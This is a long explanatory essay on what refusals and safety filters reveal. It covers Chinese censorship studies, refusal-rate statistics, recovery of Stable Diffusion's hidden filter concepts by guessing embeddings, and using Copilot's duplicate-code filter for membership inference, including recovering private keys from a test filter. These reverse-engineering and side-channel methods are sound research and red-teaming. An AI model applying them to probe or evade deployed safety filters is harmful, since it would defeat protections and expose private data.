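# What a Language Model's Refusals Reveal About Its Learned Associations

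## What a refusal boundary is and what might be read from it

AI systems such as ChatGPT answer most requests and decline some. A *refusal* is any response that declines a request, whether by a stock phrase, a change of subject or an outright block. Companies design these systems to refuse help with weapons, fraud or abuse, but the systems also refuse many harmless requests. Refusing a harmless request is called a *false positive*. Companies seldom publish their exact rules or training data, so outsiders have tried to infer both from the pattern of refusals, as well as which ideas a system links together.

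Political scientists tried this kind of inference on human censors first. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 and repeatedly checked which ones had disappeared. They wanted to decide between two theories. Under the "state critique" theory, censors remove any post that criticizes the state, its leaders or its policies. Under the "collective action potential" theory, they remove posts about events that might bring people together outside government control, whether the posts praise the government or criticize it.

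The theories predict different deletions. The researchers found 87 bursts of online discussion and traced each to a real event. For three events with potential for collective action (the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in Fuzhou over housing demolition), censors removed about 80% of posts, whether critical or supportive. For three sensitive subjects without that potential (the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices), they removed about 10%, again whether critical or supportive. They also removed a large share of posts about a run on salt that had nothing to do with the state and followed a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation. The two exceptions to the pattern were pornography and criticism of the censors, which censors removed at a high rate all the time.

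Deleted posts may differ from surviving ones in ways nobody measured, and the 2013 data missed posts that websites held back before publication. So for the experiment in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 sites, randomising which events each account wrote about and whether it supported or opposed the government. Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the post supported or opposed the government made almost no difference.

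On 66 of the sites, an automated review, apparently based on keywords, also held back some posts until a human censor had read them. The review was crude and tended to hold more pro-government posts than critical ones, apparently because posts praising an anti-corruption policy used the word "corruption" more often. The researchers inferred the likely keywords from the held posts. They later obtained a list that a software vendor supplied to websites, which gave them a rare chance for outsiders to check such inferences. Every inferred keyword about events before the list's date was on it.

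Later work narrowed the main conclusion. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, pointed out that many of the sampled posts coincided with campaigns in which the state had asked for criticism of its own proposals. They argue for a more conservative version of the thesis because the 2013 analysis put solicited and unsolicited criticism in one category. Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, found from leaked documents that Sina Weibo disobeyed 16% of government directives because it worried about censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent. Both problems recur with AI, since an observer's categories may combine requests that a system treats differently, and what a filter blocks may differ from what its owner wanted blocked.

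### The layers of a deployed system

A deployed chatbot is usually several programs run in sequence. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) describes how one component can reject a request before the main model receives it, and another can alter or suppress the model's output. Each is an *outer filter*, a separate program that can block a request or an output regardless of what the main model would have said. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) gives current examples. Llama Guard 4 classifies a request before the model writes anything. Constitutional Classifiers add a program that scores the answer as the model writes each token (a word or piece of a word) and can stop it midway.

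The main model sits between the filters, and its own refusals come from training. Developers begin with a *base model*, a network that has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of general text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers then train it on example conversations and on judgements about which of two answers is better. When these favour declining a harmful request, the model becomes more likely to decline, and the result is a *trained refusal*. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the purpose is to let a model decline inappropriate or unsupported requests instead of complying with everything.

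Howard and colleagues cite earlier findings that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of a response, and that refusal in open models depends on a single *refusal direction*. Shifting the model's internal activations along this direction makes refusal more or less likely. If safety training changes the model this superficially, much of the base model's knowledge may remain intact, and that possibility is a large part of why researchers study refusals as evidence of what a model has learned.

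It can be hard to tell from outside whether a model refused a request or a separate safety filter blocked it. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. The models complied 21% of the time, and in 2% of cases an error message showed that a safety filter had blocked the request. If a provider returned an ordinary-looking apology instead of the error, an observer couldn't tell which had happened.

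### Refusal as a probability

A language model normally picks each token at random from a weighted list of candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the most likely ones. It can therefore answer a request on one try and refuse the same request on the next. The *refusal rate* is the share of repeated attempts that end in refusal. The *refusal boundary* separates requests a system answers from requests it refuses, and in practice it lies where the refusal rate crosses a chosen level, such as one half.

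Suppose someone sends a chatbot four requests about a copyrighted song, 20 times each, and gets these (invented) results:

| Request | Refusals in 20 tries | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the song is about | 0 | 0% |
| Quote the first line | 4 | 20% |
| Quote the chorus | 13 | 65% |
| Quote the whole song | 19 | 95% |

The boundary seems to fall between the first line and the chorus, but 20 tries is a small sample. The standard error of a rate $r$ from $n$ tries is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$, which is about 0.11 for the chorus, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 44% to 86%. That range includes one half, so the chorus could lie on either side of the boundary. With 200 tries at the same rate, the interval would shrink to about 58% to 72%, which would be narrow enough to show which side the chorus is on.

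Real models are inconsistent in much this way. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four small open models, 20 times each at a range of temperatures, and had another model label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. Copyright requests were by far the least stable group. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. Its refusal rate is 50% if only outright refusals count and 85% if partial answers also count. Some of the variation comes from the labelling, since two judge models agreed on only 89% of the responses they both labelled.

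Too few repetitions can also make a boundary look sharper than it is. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) sorted 300 requests by refusal rate on four frontier models and found at most one per model between 40% and 60%. Gondil concludes that models almost always comply with a given request or almost always refuse it, with fairly sharp transitions. But each request had only about three wordings, and three tries can only give a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The nearly empty range between 40% and 60% is therefore weak evidence about how the models behave.

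All of these are *black-box* measurements: the researcher sees only inputs and outputs. With *white-box* access, to the weights and internal activations as well, repeated sampling becomes unnecessary. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) computes a refusal probability from a fixed set $S$ of typical refusal phrases:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x)=\sum_{y\in S}\prod_{t}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

To calculate the refusal probability, one multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each phrase's successive tokens, then adds the products for all the phrases. If "I cannot" has probability 0.4, "It is not appropriate" has 0.2 and the others have negligible probabilities, the refusal probability is 0.6. The method's weak point is its list of phrases, which misses refusals in unusual words. It also includes "No,", which can just as well open a good answer to a yes-or-no question.

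A single refusal rate also mixes up two properties of a system: how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and how cautious it is overall. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates them with a standard tool from the psychology of perception. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless ones, and $z$ the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

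$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

where $d'$ measures separation and $c$ is the height of the bar, a lower $c$ meaning more refusals. Take one model that refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests, and another that refuses 98% and 31%. Both have a $d'$ of about 2.55. The second has simply lowered its bar, from 0 to about −0.78. Someone who noticed only that it refuses three times as many harmless requests might credit it with new and strange associations, when it sorts requests exactly as well as the first.

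### Where an answer ends and a refusal begins

Every one of these numbers depends on what counts as a refusal, and the early studies of ChatGPT already ran into trouble here. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, set out to sort ChatGPT's responses into two piles and found a continuum. They ended up with eight types. Of the 1,706 responses in their final hand-labelled set, 1,060 complied. They counted the other 646 as refusals:

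- 346 rejected the request outright
- 215 answered a related but more acceptable question
- 61 contradicted something the question took for granted
- 21 disowned an answer and then gave it anyway
- 3 lectured the user on ethics or safety

Some of these choices are debatable. Contradicting a false premise is often the best answer available, and a response that gives a disclaimer and then an answer still answers the question. Those two types make up about an eighth of the responses counted as refusals.

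Later studies define refusal differently. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) treats a vague, partial answer as a form of refusal, Li and colleagues count partial answers as compliance, and Larsen puts them in a separate category. Refusal rates from different studies are therefore comparable only after checking how each study classifies partial answers.

Reuter and Schulze then trained classifiers on their labels. The best one recognised a refusal from ChatGPT's response with 96% accuracy. They used it to label responses to 10,000 more questions from the website Quora, and trained a second classifier to predict from the question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse. The second classifier was right on 76% of 985 hand-labelled questions, only about seven percentage points better than always predicting compliance, which would have scored about 69%. About 40% of the questions in the sample were sincere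 and the rest insincere, and ChatGPT had complied with 93% of the sincere ones and 53% of the insincere ones.

The predictive words are more interesting than the accuracy. "Trump", plural group names such as "girls", "men", "indians" and "muslims", and negative adjectives such as "stupid" predicted refusal, while "What are" predicted compliance. The data cannot show whether ChatGPT found those names and groups sensitive in themselves. As Reuter and Schulze say of the controversial figures, the model may refuse because of the name, or people may put the name in questions that it would refuse anyway. *Concept probing* tries to separate these explanations by varying one concept in a request and holding the rest fixed. Reuter and Schulze give one example, in which ChatGPT told a joke about men and declined to tell one about women. A single pair with one response each is weak evidence, but the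 design is the right one. King and colleagues made the same change when they went from observing posts to writing them.

### Embeddings

Reuter and Schulze wanted a classifier that would place Joe Biden nearer to Barack Obama than to Donald Trump, so that it could generalise from one name to another. Modern systems do this with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text or image. Similar items have embeddings that lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

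Let "dagger" be (3, 4), "kitchen knife" (4, 3) and "spoon" (4, −3). The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*. To compute it, we multiply the two lists entry by entry, add the products, and divide by the length of each arrow.

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Each of these arrows has length 5. Dagger and kitchen knife score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Dagger and spoon score (12 − 12)/25 = 0, so their arrows are at right angles.

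An outer filter might store the embedding of "dagger" and block any request whose cosine similarity with it is above 0.8. It would then block a request about kitchen knives, even though the word is on no list, and allow one about spoons. An outsider who sees the knife request fail learns that some stored concept lies within about 37 degrees of "kitchen knife", since the cosine of 37 degrees is about 0.8. More probes from other directions would narrow the region. But the closeness of knife and dagger is a property of the network that produced the embeddings, which may not be the model that writes the answers.

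### Four things an observer may want to know

Suppose a chatbot declines to write a birthday poem for a named person. One might try to infer several things from the refusal, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

The observer may want to learn the *filter's rule*, such as whether a list contains the name or a classifier scores it above some threshold. This rule belongs to an outer filter, so it could apply even if the name never appeared in the main model's training data.

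One might instead try to infer whether the *training data* included texts about this person. The narrowest version is *membership inference*, which tries to determine whether one particular item was in the data. A refusal is ambiguous evidence here, since a model might refuse because its training data contained a great deal about someone or because it contained nothing.

A third possibility is a *learned association*, a link in the model's weights between two concepts, so that the presence of one changes how the model treats the other. The model may connect the name with a crime, and the crime with requests it should decline. Such a link may come from the general training text, the later refusal training, or both.

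Finally, the model's *disposition* is what it would tend to output under stated conditions, including those in which it does not refuse. Knowing what a model associates with a person is not enough to predict what it would say about them. For example, a model that links the name to a crime might still write a kind poem if it did not refuse.

### Why a block can carry information

In computer security, a *side channel* is an unintended source of information about a system. Examples include how long a chip takes to do a calculation, how much power it draws, and what error messages a system returns. Debenedetti and colleagues apply the idea to the components around a model. They say a privacy side channel exists when an attacker can probe those components to learn significantly more about the training data, or about other users' queries, than the model alone would leak. The attacker can do this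 remotely, by sending requests and observing the responses.

Cloud storage is a simple example of the mechanism. A service that keeps one copy of each file may skip the transfer when a customer tries to upload a file it already has. This saves space, but it also lets the customer infer that somebody else has stored that file, which the service was not designed to reveal.

Any block that depends on something hidden works the same way. Each request gives the observer a yes or no, which is worth at most one bit on average, but 20 well-chosen requests can single out one possibility among about a million. Rarer outcomes are more informative. If a filter blocks 1% of requests, a block carries $-\log_2 0.01$, or about 6.6 bits, while a request that passes carries almost nothing. If a model refuses a request half the time only because of random sampling, a single try reveals almost nothing about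 what is hidden.

King and colleagues had two theories with opposite predictions, control over the posts, and a vendor's list to check the keywords against. Someone studying an AI system may have none of these, and several layers of the system can each produce the same apology. The question is how much such a person can learn from the pattern of refusals about the filter's rule, the training data, the learned associations and the unrefused dispositions, and how they would find out if they were wrong.

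## The Stable Diffusion image filter and its hidden list of concepts

In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a program that turns a written description into a picture, for anyone to download. An outer filter checked each finished picture and blacked out explicit ones. The code was public, but the developers stored the forbidden concepts only as embeddings, so nobody could read the list. Within two months, Rando, Paleka and colleagues had recovered nearly all of it (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022). A readable copy of the list then turned up, so outsiders could check their answer against it. The case is still useful for that reason, although image generators have changed a great deal since.

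In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a change to the model's documentation, natolambert explained that the concepts were "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". Another user asked for at least a broad hint of what the filter detected besides nudity. The developers later gave Rando and colleagues a different reason for hiding the concepts, which was to limit users' exposure to explicit content.

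### How the filter decides

The filter relies on CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. One half of CLIP embeds images and the other half embeds text, and training moves each picture close to its own caption. The embedding of the word "nudity" should therefore lie near the embeddings of nude pictures. The developers embedded 17 short phrases in advance and gave each one a threshold. They did the same for three "special care" concepts. Each new picture then goes through four steps:

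1. CLIP turns the finished picture into a list of 768 numbers.
2. The filter computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each special care concept. If any of the three exceeds its threshold, the filter becomes slightly stricter in the steps that follow.
3. The filter computes the similarity between the picture and each of the 17 main concepts.
4. If even one of the 17 exceeds its threshold, the filter blocks the picture.

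Let $v$ be the picture's embedding, $c_i$ the embedding of concept $i$ and $t_i$ its threshold. Each concept gets a score

$$s_i = \cos(v, c_i) - t_i + a$$

and the filter blocks the picture if any $s_i$ is above zero. The adjustment $a$ is normally 0. In *test-model / safety_checker.py*, a copy of the source code, it rises to 0.01 after a special care match, which has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. (The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix has the two values the wrong way round, though their description in prose is right.)

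Here is an example with three concepts and invented numbers:

| Concept | Similarity | Threshold | Score | Score after a special care match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.170 | 0.200 | −0.030 | −0.020 |
| B | 0.185 | 0.190 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| C | 0.150 | 0.210 | −0.060 | −0.050 |

All three scores in the fourth column are negative, so the picture passes. If it also matched a special care concept, B's score would rise above zero and the filter would block the picture, even though A and C are far below their thresholds.

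The real thresholds for the 17 concepts run from 0.18 to 0.22. They are this low because CLIP's image and text embeddings stay fairly far apart even when a picture matches its caption. The range is so narrow that a shift of 0.01 matters. Developers could also raise the adjustment by hand. According to a code comment quoted by Boykis (2022), this makes the filter stronger but also more likely to block harmless images. Boykis concludes that content safety still depended on human judgement.

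### Recovering the list

A phrase cannot be read directly from its embedding, but anyone with the same CLIP model can embed a guess and compare the two embeddings. A correct guess gives a similarity of 1. Rando and colleagues tried the 10,000 most common English words, several lists of profanities and body parts, and the names of large Reddit forums. The computation took about a minute on a rented graphics card.

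People recover weak passwords from scrambled copies in the same way, but CLIP makes guessing easier because a nearly correct phrase has a high similarity score, while a nearly correct password looks like any other wrong guess. The researchers used high-scoring single words to help guess longer entries such as "explicit content".

The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two. All 17 were about nudity or sex. None was about violence, which explained why the researchers had seen the filter let violent pictures through. The three special care concepts all depicted children. The researchers matched two exactly ("young girl" and "young child") and came close on the third.

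After they published, someone pointed them to a plain list in an obscure repository belonging to LAION, an organisation that supplies training data for AI models. The exact matches hardly needed confirming, since a wrong phrase is very unlikely to give a similarity of 1. The list was more useful for the three inexact guesses:

| Best guess | Similarity to the stored embedding | Actual phrase |
|---|---|---|
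| nipples | 0.95 | visible nipples |
| small girl | 0.94 | little girl |
| naked person | 0.93 | naked child |

Two of the guesses were good paraphrases. The third had almost the same similarity but missed that the entry was about children, which is the most important thing about it. LAION's list has five special concepts but the filter uses three, and this discrepancy remains unexplained.

Rando and colleagues had white-box access to the filter and recovered the list from its stored numbers. They could have learned from blocked pictures alone that the filter blocked nudity and allowed violence, but probably not the exact phrases on the list.

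Even a complete list does not show which pictures the filter will block. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested the filter on sexual content in a set of about 10,000 hand-labelled images. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a filter misses its targets or blocks other things, was 0.833 on images from the web and 0.727 on AI-generated ones, the kind it was built to check. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) avoided the filter because of its high false-positive rate. Researchers still use the method, though. *Hyperbolic Safety Aware Vision Language* (2025) includes similarity to the 17 phrases among its image classifiers.

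### The swimsuit test

In one well-known false positive, Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit. The request was not sexual, but the filter blocked 8 of the 15 pictures they generated with different random seeds. When they replaced Trump's name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman", the filter blocked none of the pictures.

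Eight out of 15 is 53%, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 79%. Whether the contrast with the other names could be luck depends on how many pictures each of them got, and Rando and colleagues do not give that number. Suppose Biden also had 15 attempts. If the name made no difference and the eight blocks fell at random among the 30 pictures, the chance of all eight landing on Trump would be

$$\binom{15}{8}\Big/\binom{30}{8}\approx 0.001$$

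With only three attempts for Biden, the chance would be about 0.15. Pooling the four substitutes, with three attempts for each, would lower it to about 0.003. The contrast is therefore probably real, but its significance can't be calculated from the published numbers. The researchers also happened upon this example rather than choosing the names in advance, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen.

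The blocked pictures that Rando and colleagues show all exceeded the filter's threshold for "nsfw" (short for "not safe for work"), and some also exceeded those for "uncensored" and "18+". People attach these warnings to many kinds of web content, including political content, and none of them names a body part or describes nudity. CLIP may therefore have linked Trump with being controversial or unsuitable rather than with nudity. This is a guess, but anyone with the filter's code could test it by comparing the scores for "nsfw" and "nude" on many pictures of politicians.

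### Was it CLIP or the picture?

Rando and colleagues blame CLIP, which they say places pictures of Trump close to the "nsfw" concept. Their experiment cannot establish this, because changing the name in the prompt also changes the picture. Stable Diffusion may have drawn Trump with more bare skin than Biden, or in a different pose. The two causes may also have combined, with a swimsuit bringing every picture close to the threshold and Trump's face pushing some of them over it. Early versions of Stable Diffusion also used CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, so a link in CLIP between Trump and "nsfw" could have affected the drawing as well as the check.

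Testing the filter on real photographs would help separate these explanations. If it scored photographs of Trump higher than photographs of other men in similar clothes and poses, the image generator could not be responsible. If it did not, the next step would be to have people rate the generated pictures for nudity without knowing which prompt produced each one. The researchers published a tool that runs the filter on any image, so the first test would have been easy.

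Their paper does include one example that points towards CLIP. The filter also blocked some abstract images, which matched both "nude" and a special care concept. Explicit content is unlikely to explain those blocks.

Other studies suggest that both explanations are realistic. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three nudity classifiers on existing artworks, and two of them wrongly flagged works showing women significantly more often than works showing men. No image generator was involved, although the works may have differed in how much of the body they showed. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) supports the other explanation, that the link is in the generated pictures. It used people instead of a filter to judge AI-generated pictures, and they rated those from negatively worded prompts as less safe for work, whatever the gender of the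 person depicted. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) has the same problem as the swimsuit test. It uses a nudity detector to measure how Stable Diffusion depicts women and men, and acknowledges that such detectors may themselves flag women more often.

### Unintended triggers in newer systems

Later studies test many more prompts, usually without access to the filter. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested several image systems on harmless prompts written to look risky, with 200 in each of nine categories. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the same kind of CLIP concept filter blocked 2.0% of the prompts overall, including 7.5% of the sexual prompts, the highest rate in any category, and 1.5% of the violence prompts. A different image checker, on FLUX1.1-Pro at its strictest setting, blocked 35.9% overall, including 86.5% of the violence prompts and 3.0% of the copyright prompts. An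 outsider could have guessed from these rates alone that the first filter mainly targeted sexual content and that the second also covered violence.

The rates reveal less about what sets off each filter. FLUX1.1-Pro blocked 72.5% of harmless prompts about illegal activities but only 58.4% of harmful ones, so in that category it was reacting to something other than harm. The image generator DALL-E 3 refused 18.5% of harmless prompts when Cheng and colleagues used it through its programming interface and 51.7% when they used it through ChatGPT. They suspect the ChatGPT version had stricter filters. If they are right, most of its refusals reflect OpenAI's policy for that product and are poor evidence about the image generator.

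Commercial systems also use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. They sent 8,960 prompts about everyday life in different countries to three systems and retried each refused prompt up to five times. Imagen 4 refused none, while DALL-E 3 produced no picture for 152 prompts and GPT-Image-1.5 produced none for 105. These two systems disproportionately blocked political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries. The rewriting often added stereotyped details, so a later filter might block a picture because of something the user never mentioned.

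Sometimes it is unclear whether a missing picture is a refusal. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests and 44.0% of those about race, while GPT Image 2 failed on 0.3%. Dai and colleagues attributed Nano Banana 2's failures to prompts that combine a demographic noun with a request to describe people. But one prompt that failed on all three attempts asked for "a bartender being described after taking a customer's order", which mentions no race or religion. Dai and colleagues also saw Nano Banana 2 return text instead of an image in its chat interface, so it may have treated some of these prompts as requests for a written description.

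Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) made the best-controlled of these comparisons in *Physiognomy Revisited*. They asked two models to make each of 1,002 AI-generated faces look gay or straight, in combination with one of four ethnic identities. Because the starting face stayed the same, they could compare refusals between requests that differed by a single word. OpenAI's model refused "gay" more often than "straight", and sometimes gave different answers to identical requests. It still refused 17% to 30% of requests after five tries, depending on the source of the faces. Google's Gemini refused about 0.1% or less.

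Datta and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifiers were right 83% to 84% of the time on Gemini's pictures and 87% to 88% on those from OpenAI's model. Gemini linked sexual orientation with appearance nearly as strongly as OpenAI's model did, but it refused far less often, so its refusals gave almost no sign of the association.

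## GitHub Copilot's duplicate-code filter and the contents of the training data

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that suggests the next lines of a program as a developer types. Its early versions ran on Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on public code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. Models like Codex sometimes reproduce their training code word for word, which may breach the original author's licence. In June 2022, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the company therefore let developers block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks.

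Debenedetti and colleagues used this outer filter for membership inference, to work out which code was in Copilot's training data. If a filter blocks everything in the training data, any text that gets through was not in it. By testing code from different dates, they estimated when GitHub stopped collecting the data.

### How a filter checks text against a huge dataset

GitHub has not published exactly how its filter works, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built their own for *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Each time the model selects a token, their filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, the model must use a different one.

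Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text at every step would be too slow, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a sequence, a program runs it through seven fixed formulas, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets those seven bits to 1. To check a sequence later, the program runs it through the same formulas and looks at the bits they pick. If any bit is still 0, the program never added that sequence. If all seven are 1, it probably did, but other sequences may have set those bits instead.

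For a false-positive rate $p$, a Bloom filter needs

$$\frac{m}{N}=\frac{-\ln p}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

bits per stored sequence. At the 1% rate that Ippolito and colleagues chose, this comes to about 9.6 bits, little more than one character of ordinary text. A Bloom filter never misses a sequence it has stored, but it blocks about one new sequence in a hundred by mistake. A pass is therefore conclusive evidence about the stored list, while a block is only strong evidence.

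The stored list can also be smaller than the training data. To save space, the researchers left out sequences that occurred fewer than ten times. Their largest test model reproduced more than 12,000 training passages word for word without the filter and four with it. All four were too rare to be on the list. Anyone who assumed the filter was perfect would have wrongly concluded that those four passages were not in the training data.

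The filter also missed near-copies. When it ruled out a token, the model often chose a synonym or a different punctuation mark instead, and the result still read as a copy. Ippolito and colleagues found the same with Copilot, which produced famous code with renamed variables, and sometimes long passages with only the capitalisation or spacing changed.

### What a suggestion or a block reveals

Suppose an outsider gives a model the first half of a passage and checks whether it produces the exact second half. With an ideal filter, if the ending appears, the passage was not in the training data. If it does not appear, either the filter blocked it or the model favoured another continuation.

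Here is an example with invented numbers. An outsider tests 200 passages, of which 100 are in the training data. Left to itself, the model would complete 60 of those 100 correctly, and 20 of the other 100. With the filter on, the results are:

| | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ending appears | 0 | 20 |
| Ending does not appear | 100 | 80 |

Each of the 20 endings that appear proves that its passage was not in the data. A missing ending is only weak evidence that a passage was in the data, because just 100 of the 180 passages with missing endings were. That is 56%, barely higher than the 50% the outsider started with.

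Copilot users can turn the filter off, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that doing so shows whether the filter blocked an ending or the model never produced it. In the example, 80 endings appear with the filter off. When the outsider turns it on, 60 disappear. Nothing else has changed, so those 60 must be in the training data and the remaining 20 must be absent from it. The other 120 passages stay unresolved because the model never completed them.

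The comparison assumes that the model gives the same answer each time. If it samples tokens at random, an ending can also be missing by chance. An ending that appears in 70% of tries with the filter off has a 30% chance of being absent from a single try with the filter on, even if the filter doesn't block it. The chance of it being absent from all five of five tries is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%, so a few repetitions are enough to largely rule out chance.

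When users cannot turn a filter off, Debenedetti and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by giving the model a context that makes the ending by far the most likely continuation. If the model would then complete all 200 passages without the filter, the filter would block exactly the 100 in the training data, and every missing ending would identify a passage from that data. The same leak could expose secrets. The researchers recovered most of the private keys they had added to a test model's filter.

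### Dating Copilot's data

Debenedetti and colleagues ran their experiment on tqdm, a popular Python library that displays progress bars. Its public history records the date of every commit, or saved change. They sampled commits that added code still present in the latest version, and tested whether Copilot could produce that code with the filter on.

It could do so for every sampled commit made after October 2021, but for a smaller share of earlier ones. The researchers concluded that GitHub had probably last collected training data in October 2021. They noted that this matched the cut-off of other OpenAI models from the period, such as text-davinci-003.

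The filter also failed to block some commits from before October 2021. The researchers count these as false positives of their test, since the code was presumably in the data and an ideal filter would have blocked it. Some of the added code may have been too short to trigger the filter, or Copilot's version may have differed slightly from the original.

Fuzzy matching can cause the opposite error. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that Copilot's filter also blocks code that only resembles something on its list. If so, a block does not prove that the exact code was on the list. Both errors make the result for any single commit unreliable. But neither is likely to produce a sudden change at one date, and fuzzy matching should have made the change more gradual, since new code in a project often resembles the old. However, the estimate comes from a single project.

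### Did the experiment date the training data or the filter's index?

A bigger problem is that the filter's list may not be the same as the training data. In August 2023, a month before Debenedetti and colleagues released their paper, GitHub (2023) said the filter compares suggestions with "an index of all the public code on GitHub.com". Such an index can have its own cut-off date.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, offers a similar code check to customers of its Azure cloud service, using a matching system supplied by GitHub. When the check was in preview in 2024, Microsoft's *Quickstart* warned that its index was current only through November 6, 2021. That is within weeks of the date from the tqdm experiment, so the researchers may have found when the index was last updated instead of when the training data ends.

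This inference could be wrong. Microsoft's copy of the index may have been older than the one Copilot was using in 2023. GitHub may also have made the index and the training set from the same snapshot, in which case the October date would be right for both. One test would have been to turn the filter off and measure how often Copilot completed long passages from each month without help. A sharp fall after October 2021 would have suggested a cutoff in the training data, because the index has no effect when the filter is off.

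If the filter's index contains all the training code plus other public code, code that gets through was not in the training data, but a block shows only that the code was public. If the index is older than the training data, even code that gets through may have been in the training data.

Today the index clearly differs from the training data. Copilot offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI, and GitHub applies the same check for public code to all of them when a user chooses to block matches. A single index is very unlikely to be the training set for all four companies' models. GitHub says the index covers all public repositories on its site, excludes private code and code stored elsewhere, and is updated every few months. The Azure version is less up to date, and Microsoft gives its cut-off as April 6, 2023.

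The filter still compares about 150 characters of a suggestion and the code around it with the index. Users who choose "Block" do not see matches or near matches in most Copilot products. Users who choose "Allow" can see the address and licence of each matching file, so nobody needs a side channel to learn that a piece of code is in the index. Matches occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

GitHub's *Application card* warns that three newer products (a cloud agent, a command-line tool and the app builder Spark) may produce matching code even with "Block" selected. A suggestion that appears under that setting therefore no longer proves that the code is missing from the index.

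### Why private training does not make the filter private

Developers can train a model in a way that provably limits how much it reveals about any one training example. The usual standard is *differential privacy*. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let $M$ be the training method. Then for every set of possible outcomes $S$,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

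If $\varepsilon$ is 1, adding or removing one example can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance $\delta$. Developers achieve this by limiting each example's effect on each training step and adding random noise.

The guarantee covers the trained model, but a filter consults the original data again, without noise, whenever the model produces an answer. Suppose the model would produce a certain passage with probability 0.9, perhaps because the user has just typed it. If the passage is not in the data, it appears 90% of the time. If it is in the data, the filter blocks it every time. The guarantee would then require

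$$0.9\le e^{\varepsilon}\times 0+\delta$$

which is false for every $\varepsilon$ when $\delta$ is a typical value such as 0.00001. The model itself may have learned almost nothing from the passage, but the complete system still reveals that it was there.

Debenedetti and colleagues measured a similar failure in deduplication, the removal of near-copies from a dataset before training. They added 256 near-copies of one image, so that removing that image from the original dataset changed 256 examples in the deduplicated one. The calculation for training alone gave an $\varepsilon$ of 1, which means that one example can change the odds by a factor of at most 2.7. Their test showed that the whole system had an $\varepsilon$ of at least 7.5, which raises that limit to a factor of at least 1,800. A valid guarantee would have to cover filtering as well as training.

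### Membership inference without a filter

A filter like the one Debenedetti and colleagues describe gives strong evidence about the training data because its rule depends directly on that data. Adding one document can make an output impossible. But the filter only compares strings of characters, so a blocked piece of tqdm code does not show what the model has learned to associate with tqdm. Trained refusals may reflect such associations, but they depend on the data much less directly. A model may also refuse because it has learned nothing about the subject.

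Without a filter, an outsider has to look for the small changes that training on a document leaves in the model. Most methods rely on the probabilities the model assigns to a document's tokens, since training on a text tends to make it more predictable to the model. Researchers often evaluate these methods by AUC, the chance that a random training document gets a higher score than a random document from outside the training data, which is 0.5 for guessing.

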